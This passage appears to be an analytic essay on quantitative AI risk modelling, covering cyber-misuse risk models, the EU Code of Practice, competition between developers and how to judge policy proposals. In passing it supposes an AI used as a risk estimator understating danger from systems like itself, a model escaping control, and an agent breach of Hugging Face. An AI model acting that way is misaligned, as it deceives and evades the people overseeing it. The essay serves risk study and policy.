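### What current AI risk models calculate

Wisakanto and co-authors adapted these engineering methods in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Assessors begin with features of an AI system, such as what it can do, what it knows and what tools or access it has. They then trace how each feature could lead to harm, and work backwards from possible harms to the features that would make them possible. According to Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the suggested formula for likelihood is:

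P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Assessors record their assumptions and give each result as a broad band instead of an exact probability, which avoids false precision. Searching through many features makes them less likely to overlook a danger, but Murray and colleagues warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

Murray and colleagues work mainly at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks. Their own method goes further towards exact figures and has six steps:

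1. Choose a few representative scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. In cybersecurity, their categories produce 560 combinations, so they keep only the most plausible and important.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts that each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI.
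4. Choose tests of AI systems that bear on each quantity.
5. Ask experts how the quantities would change if attackers had a system that could pass tests of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates in a computer simulation that draws thousands of possible values and shows the range of results.

For example, suppose that 100 criminals each attempt four attacks a year, that 5 per cent of the attacks succeed, and that each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected damage is $40 million a year. If AI raised these numbers to 120 criminals, six attempts, 8 per cent and $2.5 million, the expected damage would be $144 million a year, 3.6 times as much, although none of the four numbers would have doubled.

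Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad estimates. They gave a cybersecurity specialist 12 probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons for those three. The specialist objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved one person in a field with many past cases, and noticing a badly wrong number is easier than supplying the right one.

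In a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett and co-authors applied the method to several kinds of cyberattack. They used an established list of attackers' techniques to divide each attack into stages, and two tests of hacking ability to estimate how much AI would help. Jackson and colleagues report that AI increased the estimated risk across these kinds of attack, but for different reasons. In some cases it made attackers more skilled, and in others it let them attack more often or allowed less skilled people to take part.

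These models mostly begin with an existing AI system or a given level of ability. Competition between developers comes earlier in the causal chain, because it may affect when the system appears, how well its developer tested it and which safeguards it has. SaferAI's method compares a world in which attackers use AI with one in which they do not, so it does not estimate how the risk would change if developers faced less competition. Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for diffuse risks that build up through a series of effects over time.

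A modeller could include competition by running such a model twice, once with the abilities and safeguards expected under intense competition and once with those expected under mild competition. The difference between the results would be the effect of competition on that kind of attack. This would connect a societal factor to a measurable harm, but the modeller would first need figures for link 1 that other research has not yet supplied.

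*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), also led by Jackson, proposes a Bayesian network for deciding when a cyber risk has become intolerable. The network includes AI capabilities, defenders' abilities and protective measures. Such a network could more easily include competition as a separate condition. Readers could then see the assumption about competition, though it might still be wrong.

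### Missing data and the problem of validation

Jackson and colleagues based their paper partly on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and policy. The specialists found problems with all three main sources of data. Tests of AI systems show whether a system has an ability, but not how often people will use it to cause harm. Incident reports often leave out the part that AI played. Experts, the third source, can fill some of the gaps, but they need data from tests or incidents to make informed estimates.

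Measuring AI's effect requires a baseline without AI, which is becoming harder to establish. As more attackers use AI, researchers will see fewer attacks carried out without it, so they may have to run experiments comparing people who attempt a task with AI to people who attempt it without. Loss of control has no such baseline, because an AI system cannot escape control in a world without AI.

SaferAI and others have tried using language models as experts, because few people understand both AI and a particular danger. In some studies, the models' estimates correlated well with human experts' estimates. But models trained on the same public writing that the experts have read may repeat the experts' mistakes. A capable system might also have a reason to understate the danger from systems like itself.

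Checking the finished models is harder still. An insurer can compare its estimates of flood damage with records of past floods, but the catastrophes that these AI risk models describe have not happened. The workshop paper suggests testing parts of a model instead. For example, a controlled trial could measure how much AI helps beginners with one stage of a cyberattack, and researchers could compare the result with the model's figure for that stage. A close match would support that figure but would not validate the rest of the model.

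Modellers can also change each uncertain number and see how much the result changes. If doubling a number hardly affects the result, an error in it matters little. If a small change reverses the result, the model should not guide a decision that depends on that number. These checks can still miss the most important route to harm if the model leaves it out.

Many specialists at the workshop favoured using several models with different structures, as climate scientists do. Two models might disagree about how much damage to expect but agree that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another, which could be enough to choose between the safeguards. Agreement is weaker evidence if the models share an assumption, just as it is among experts who think alike. For example, if every model leaves out competition, their agreement does not show that competition is unimportant.

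A model that covers only some routes to harm gives at best a lower limit on the total risk. This may be good enough for comparing safeguards, but a regulator that wants to know whether a system is safe needs an upper limit. Jackson and colleagues limited their discussion mainly to cyberattacks, some forms of loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### What European rules ask for

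The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, commits its signatories to using some of these methods. Developers of the most advanced models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 3.3, they agree to model systemic risks, which means working out how a model could lead to large-scale harm. Separately, they agree to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Their methods must be at least "state of the art", but the Code does not define this term. According to Jackson and colleagues, specialists have not agreed on a definition either.

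The Code requires developers to consider four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Competition is not one of them, so a developer could model in detail how its system might escape control without considering whether pressure from rivals had shortened the tests meant to prevent it.

Developers also have a conflict of interest, because a company that estimated how much competition had weakened its own safety work would be producing evidence against itself. Some of the workshop's specialists wanted developers to draft a risk model and independent evaluators to challenge it with their own information. For link 1, the evaluators would need access to launch schedules and records of cancelled tests, as well as to the AI system.

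## When a chain is too loose to guide a decision

A causal chain is useful to a regulator or funder only if it helps them compare possible actions. They need an action that somebody could carry out and an alternative, which may be doing nothing. They also need to know whether the action would raise or lower the risk overall, and to estimate the size of the effect well enough to tell whether the same money or political effort would do more good elsewhere.

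The claim "Competition between AI developers raises existential risk" is too loose to guide a decision because it doesn't specify an action or an alternative to compare it with. A more useful claim would be "Six weeks of compulsory testing by AISI before each frontier release would lower the risk, compared with today's voluntary tests." This claim may be false, but evidence for or against it could help a government decide whether to make testing compulsory.

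### Vaguely defined interventions

A dispute in epidemiology shows why the action matters. Many studies estimate how much obesity shortens life by comparing the death rates of people with different body mass indexes (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height). Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, objected that such studies do not specify how anyone's BMI would change. Two people might both lower their BMI from 32 to 27, one by exercising and the other by taking up smoking, but their risks of death would probably differ. A doctor therefore cannot use a single figure for the effect of obesity to predict what a particular treatment would do.

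Pearl (2018) replied in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* that this reasoning would make even the idea of obesity-related medical costs undefined. He thinks obesity has effects of its own, which the side effects of treatments only make harder to measure. A 2015 post on his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, compares the opposite view to denying that stars move because telescopes are imperfect. In *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) also think it is too narrow to study only causes that people can change. Heat waves cause deaths although nobody can prevent them, and researchers regarded high cholesterol as a cause of heart disease long before statins could lower it effectively.

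These are good replies for science, where it is worth knowing that something is harmful before anyone can treat it. They don't help someone choose an AI policy. Like a doctor choosing between treatments, that person needs to know what each option does, including its side effects.

"Reduce competition" is even vaguer than "reduce obesity", because BMI at least has an agreed scale. It could mean any of these actions:

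- A merger of two frontier developers would end the rivalry between them, but not the pressure from other developers. It would also remove a company that had a reason to expose the other's faults.
- A treaty between the United States and China could relieve pressure on developers in both countries, if each government could check that the other was complying.
- Common testing rules would leave the number of rivals and the value of winning unchanged, but developers could no longer gain time by skipping the tests.
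- Export controls on advanced chips would probably increase the American lead, but might also make China more hostile.

Export controls could either raise or lower the risk. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone knows every team's capability, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. If export controls increased the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.8 (invented numbers), the safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5, so the chance of disaster would rise from 40 to 50 per cent. If enmity rose only to 0.6, the chance of disaster would instead fall to 33 per cent.

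When several actions change the same factor, comparing their results can sometimes show whether that factor caused those results. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a suggestion by Yanovski and colleagues for weight-loss trials: if several treatments reduce weight through different mechanisms and improve health by similar amounts, the weight loss itself is probably responsible. Similarly, if mergers and treaties in other industries were followed by similar increases in safety testing, reduced competition would be a likely explanation. If testing increased after treaties but decreased after mergers, an average effect of "competition" would not reliably predict the effect of either.

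*Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* describes a common rule that researchers should study a factor as a cause only if interventions on it are well defined, and reports much debate about which interventions qualify. A practical standard for a policy is that two officials who read the proposal separately would do roughly the same thing.

### Factors that appear in every scenario

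A factor that stays the same under every option does not help us choose between them, even if it is a major cause of the risk. Competition, for example, appears in many accounts of AI catastrophe, and the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated it among the most severe risks. Suppose a testing law would lower existential risk from 8 to 6 per cent but leave competition unchanged. The law would remove 2 percentage points whether competition accounts for a tenth of the risk or nearly all of it.

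Competition may still matter as a condition that a policy has to withstand. If it is likely to remain fierce, a voluntary pledge that slows a developer down may fail sooner than a law that applies to all developers. Knowing this helps a government choose between them, even though neither would reduce competition.

### Chains that no observation could count against

Competition could explain both why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and why it released GPT-6.2 Astra. But someone who would have taken either a delay or a release as evidence that competition leads to too little safety work (link 1) has not tested that link, because neither decision could have counted against it.

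Supporters of link 1 could avoid this problem by predicting in advance, for example, that a developer will test its models for at least two weeks longer when its nearest rival is more than three months behind. If the next ten releases showed no such pattern, they would have to become less confident in the link. Ten releases might be too few to detect a difference of a day or two, so the prediction needs to include the size of the effect.

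Link 4, from loss of control to irreversible catastrophe, makes a definite claim but lacks cases to test it against. A case in which people lost control of a dangerous system and later regained it would count against the link. More data could eventually help, which is not true of a claim that its supporters can adjust to fit anything.

### The case for caution

Even a precisely defined action has effects that nobody can trace. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves asks when this should worry people who want to do good. Helping an old lady across the road slightly delays other people, which can affect which children they conceive, and one of those children might become a dictator. But not helping her could also lead to a dictator's birth in an exactly parallel way. Neither story is more plausible, so they cancel out when comparing the expected values of the two choices. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness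 and does not consider it a problem.

Complex cluelessness, which is harder to dismiss, arises when there are specific reasons to think one action would have better indirect effects, different reasons to think the alternative would, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves gives the example of charities that distribute malaria bednets. Evaluators usually count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving those children also affects the size of the population for decades, which could matter more than the direct benefit. The arguments that a larger population would be good don't mirror the arguments that it would be bad, so evaluators can't assume that they cancel out.

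A merger between AI developers could likewise affect risk in opposite directions. It might leave more time for testing, but it might also concentrate power in one company. There is no common scale for working out how many weeks of testing would compensate for a given concentration of power.

Greaves explores the idea that a person in this position should hold a set of probabilities, including every one that the evidence does not rule out, instead of a single probability. If the merger has the higher expected value under some of these probabilities and leaving the companies separate has the higher expected value under others, expected value does not identify the better choice. One possible rule allows either choice. Greaves thinks this makes the situation too much like choosing between two options known to be equally good, which most people do without discomfort. She tentatively prefers an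 account in which it is indeterminate which choice is permissible.

This could be a reason not to act on the example chain until its net direction is clearer, but Greaves points out that governments decide whether to go to war or raise taxes for schools, and individuals decide whether to have children, when the arguments are just as hard to weigh. She writes that constant paralysis over such decisions looks more like a pathology than a sensible response. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), however, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

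Inaction also rests on a causal guess. A government that leaves developers to compete assumes that the present course is no worse than the alternatives, and the evidence for this is no better than for the example chain. Waiting is easier to defend when an action would be hard to undo. If a merger turns out badly, separating the companies again may be impossible, whereas a government that waits can still approve the merger later. The case for waiting is weaker if the opportunity to act might disappear, for example because developers will soon be too far ahead for regulators to catch up.

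### The case for acting anyway

Somebody who does not know how strong each link is may still be able to weaken the chain. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows enough people to survive and recover. To cause extinction, a danger has to get through all three:

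p = c × g × e

The probability that the danger causes a catastrophe is c, the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global is g, and the probability that the global catastrophe leads to extinction is e. Halving any one of them halves p, whatever the other two are. We can therefore compare two measures against the same danger by how much each reduces its own factor, even if nobody knows the total risk.

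The approach also shows why a measure need not act on the societal factor at the start of a chain. With the invented probabilities for the example chain, the risk of catastrophe was 1.32 per cent under intense competition and 1.08 per cent without it. Halving the probability of a dangerous release while competition remained intense would reduce the risk to 0.91 per cent. This reduces the risk more than ending intense competition would, because it also prevents dangerous releases with other causes.

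Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out interactions between the layers and that some probabilities are hard to halve. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, for example, there may be little anyone can do to stop the damage from becoming global. They also note that a person or machine trying to kill everyone could anticipate the survivors' plans, so defences that would work in an accident might fail against a hostile AI system.

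Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also take risk factors seriously, because one factor can weaken several layers of defence. Their example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. The airport was congested because a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights to it, so planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. The attack removed a safeguard against collisions but did not cause one by itself. They leave open whether it is more effective to reduce such factors or to tackle specific dangers.

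In a 2013 talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead considered a similar choice, between working on specific challenges and improving humanity's general capacity to deal with whatever happens. The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* separates two features that this contrast can hide: the number of steps between an action and its intended effect, and the number of paths. Promoting peace could reduce existential risk by many paths, each with many steps, while distributing bednets saves lives by one path with few steps. The example chain has several steps but only one path, so a policy that depends on it alone has no other way to achieve its effect if a link is false.

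Supporters of broad work often appeal to history. Beckstead imagines somebody in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a novel and wants future generations to have something like it. That person could achieve more by teaching or defending science than by drawing telephones. Similarly, the writer Gwern Branwen imagines an Englishman of the same period who wants to prevent the destruction of humanity and so spends his life studying the Devil.

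According to the EA Forum, Ord replies that these comparisons may be misleading because most existential risk today comes from technologies developed since about the mid-20th century, so people now have a better idea of where to aim. He adds that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times as much funding as targeted work, so extra money for targeted work should go further. This reply is strong if the money would go to a well-understood danger, but less convincing if people know little more about the final links in a chain leading to an AI catastrophe than the Englishman knew about the end of the world.

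Broad work could also do harm through many paths. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, illustrates this with a rough calculation of the effect of completing a century of development a year early. He assumes a 1 per cent chance of war between major nuclear powers in that century, a 1 per cent chance that it becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1 per cent chance that such a war causes extinction. If faster development made war between these powers 1 per cent less likely, extinction risk would fall by one in 100 million. For a civilisation that could otherwise expect to last ten billion years, this is an expected gain of 100 years. Beckstead accepts that another calculation might show a loss of 100 years. He thinks the effects are unlikely to cancel out, but an effect that may be large in either direction gives no reason to speed development up or slow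 it down.

Another argument for acting is that some measures are worthwhile even if the last links in the chain are false. Protecting Hugging Face would have been reason enough for OpenAI to improve its isolation and monitoring of AI agents in July 2026, whatever its view on irreversible catastrophe. But a company that counts only the cost of break-ins will stop improving its monitoring once further improvements cost more than the break-ins they prevent, which may be well short of what a risk of extinction would justify. Greaves's bednet example also shows that a measure can have reliable near-term benefits without our knowing whether its long-run effects are good or bad. This is a greater concern for a merger, which could concentrate power permanently, than for better monitoring of test environments.

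### When a wide range of effects still settles the choice

A very uncertain estimate can be good enough for one choice and useless for another. Suppose a government can fund only one of two measures. Measure A reduces competition, which removes a tenth of any net existential risk that competition adds. Measure B does not affect competition and reduces existential risk by a known amount.

In the example chain, competition adds 0.24 percentage points to the risk, but the true value of each of the four links may be half or double the estimate. If half and double are equally likely and the errors are independent, there are five possible totals. The last column of the table is for the case where competition also prevents 0.30 points of risk through other paths. All figures except the probabilities are in percentage points, and a minus sign means that Measure A increases the risk.

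| Links with double the estimated value | Probability | Risk added through the chain | Reduction from A, chain only | Reduction from A, with offsetting paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25% | 0.015 | 0.0015 | −0.0285 |
| One | 25% | 0.06 | 0.006 | −0.024 |
| Two | 37.5% | 0.24 | 0.024 | −0.006 |
| Three | 25% | 0.96 | 0.096 | 0.066 |
| Four | 6.25% | 3.84 | 0.384 | 0.354 |
| Average | | 0.586 | 0.059 | 0.029 |

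Without offsetting paths, the 256-fold range in the estimates for A often does not matter. A is better than B in every row if B reduces the risk by 0.001 points, and worse in every row if B reduces it by 0.5 points. In either case, more research on the four links would not change the decision.

The choice is harder if B reduces the risk by 0.01 points. A then has about a 69 per cent chance of being better, and its average effect is nearly six times as large. A is the better choice for the largest expected reduction, but someone who wants a guaranteed improvement might reasonably prefer B.

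With offsetting paths included, A increases the risk in three of the five rows, which have a combined probability of about 69 per cent. It still reduces the risk on average, but more than three-quarters of that average comes from the single row in which all four links have double their estimated values. Another analyst might think each link is twice as likely to have half its estimated value as double. The chain would then add an average of 0.24 points of risk, less than the 0.30 that competition prevents, so A would increase the risk on average. There is too little evidence on links 3 and 4 to choose between the two analysts, so the calculation does not establish even whether A is better than doing nothing.

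More research on the offsetting paths could help a great deal here. If it showed that these paths prevent less than 0.015 points of risk, A would be better than doing nothing in every row. More precise figures for link 1 alone could not establish that.

### Six questions for a proposal

Six questions can show whether a proposal is specific enough to evaluate and where its support is weakest. The table applies them to three proposals in their general form.

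| Question | "Slow the race" | Mandatory testing before release | More funding for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the factor measurable? | Partly: computing power is, pressure on managers is not | Yes for the length of tests, less so for their quality | Yes, once somebody defines safety research |
| Is the alternative named? | No | Yes, if the comparison is with today's voluntary tests | Not unless the proposal says what else the money could buy |
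| Does each link have evidence? | Mixed for link 1, some for link 2, little for links 3 and 4 | Link 1 is unnecessary; some for link 2, little for links 3 and 4 | Good for repairing known faults, weak for finding unknown ones |
| Have offsetting paths been considered? | Not in the slogan: careless developers might overtake careful ones | Only if the law covers accidents during tests and false confidence after a pass | Only if funders consider whether the research would also speed up AI |
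| Is the size bounded? | No | Partly: tests cannot stop flaws that they do not detect | The cost is, but the benefit is not |
| Does the action move the factor? | It depends who slows down and how | Yes, if a failed test blocks the release | Yes, if the money adds research that would not otherwise happen |

"Slow the race" is a poor guide to decisions mainly because it covers several different actions. Rodriguez discusses voluntary restraint, safety checkpoints and limits on computing power. Voluntary restraint may barely affect the overall pace, and she argues that pausing will set a company back further as AI takes over AI research, because a rival could then make several months' progress during a one-month pause. Under a checkpoint system, a company whose model reached a dangerous level of ability would have to show that it could control the model before making it more powerful. But the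 dangerous model would already exist, so somebody could steal it, or it might try to escape.

A limit on the computing power used to train a single model would take effect earlier, but it would become less effective as developers learned to do more with the same chips. If efficiency doubled every year (an invented rate), a fixed limit would allow the equivalent of four times as much computing after two years. Rodriguez describes a limit that rises slowly, which would weaken even faster unless regulators adjusted it for efficiency.

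A more specific proposal would be for the United States and China to agree to a two-year limit, with inspections, on the computing power used in any training run. Computing power can be measured, and the limit can be compared with having no agreement. Analysts could then estimate whether inspectors would detect cheating and how quickly gains in efficiency would undermine the limit. Amodei's suggestion that companies wait before using much more powerful models to build their successors is also specific enough to evaluate this way.

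The answers are clearer for mandatory testing, partly because it does not depend on why companies test too little. Its main weakness is the quality of the tests. If existing tests could detect 40 per cent of dangerous flaws (an invented figure), even perfect enforcement would leave the other 60 per cent undetected. A law that covered only releases would also have missed the breach of Hugging Face. Extending the law to powerful models that companies use internally would close that gap, but regulators would need to know which models those companies had.

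For safety research, the greatest uncertainty is how much research the money would add. If a government gave developers $100 million for safety research and they cut their own spending on it by $40 million, the net increase would be only $60 million. Grants to independent researchers might avoid this, but those researchers may lack access to the most capable models. It would be more useful for a funder to compare the extra research with spending the same sum on monitoring than with doing no research.

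The answers should not be added up as a score, because some failures are more serious than others. Without a named alternative, there is nothing to compare the action with, and an action that does not change the factor cannot reduce risk through it. Weak evidence for a link, or a benefit whose size has not been bounded, is easier to accept when the action is inexpensive, reversible and useful for other reasons. By these standards, a government could justify mandatory testing on present evidence if it revised the tests as researchers learned what the tests missed. An agreement to limit computing power might reduce the risk by more, but it would need better evidence, because a badly designed one could give the lead in AI to whoever cheated.
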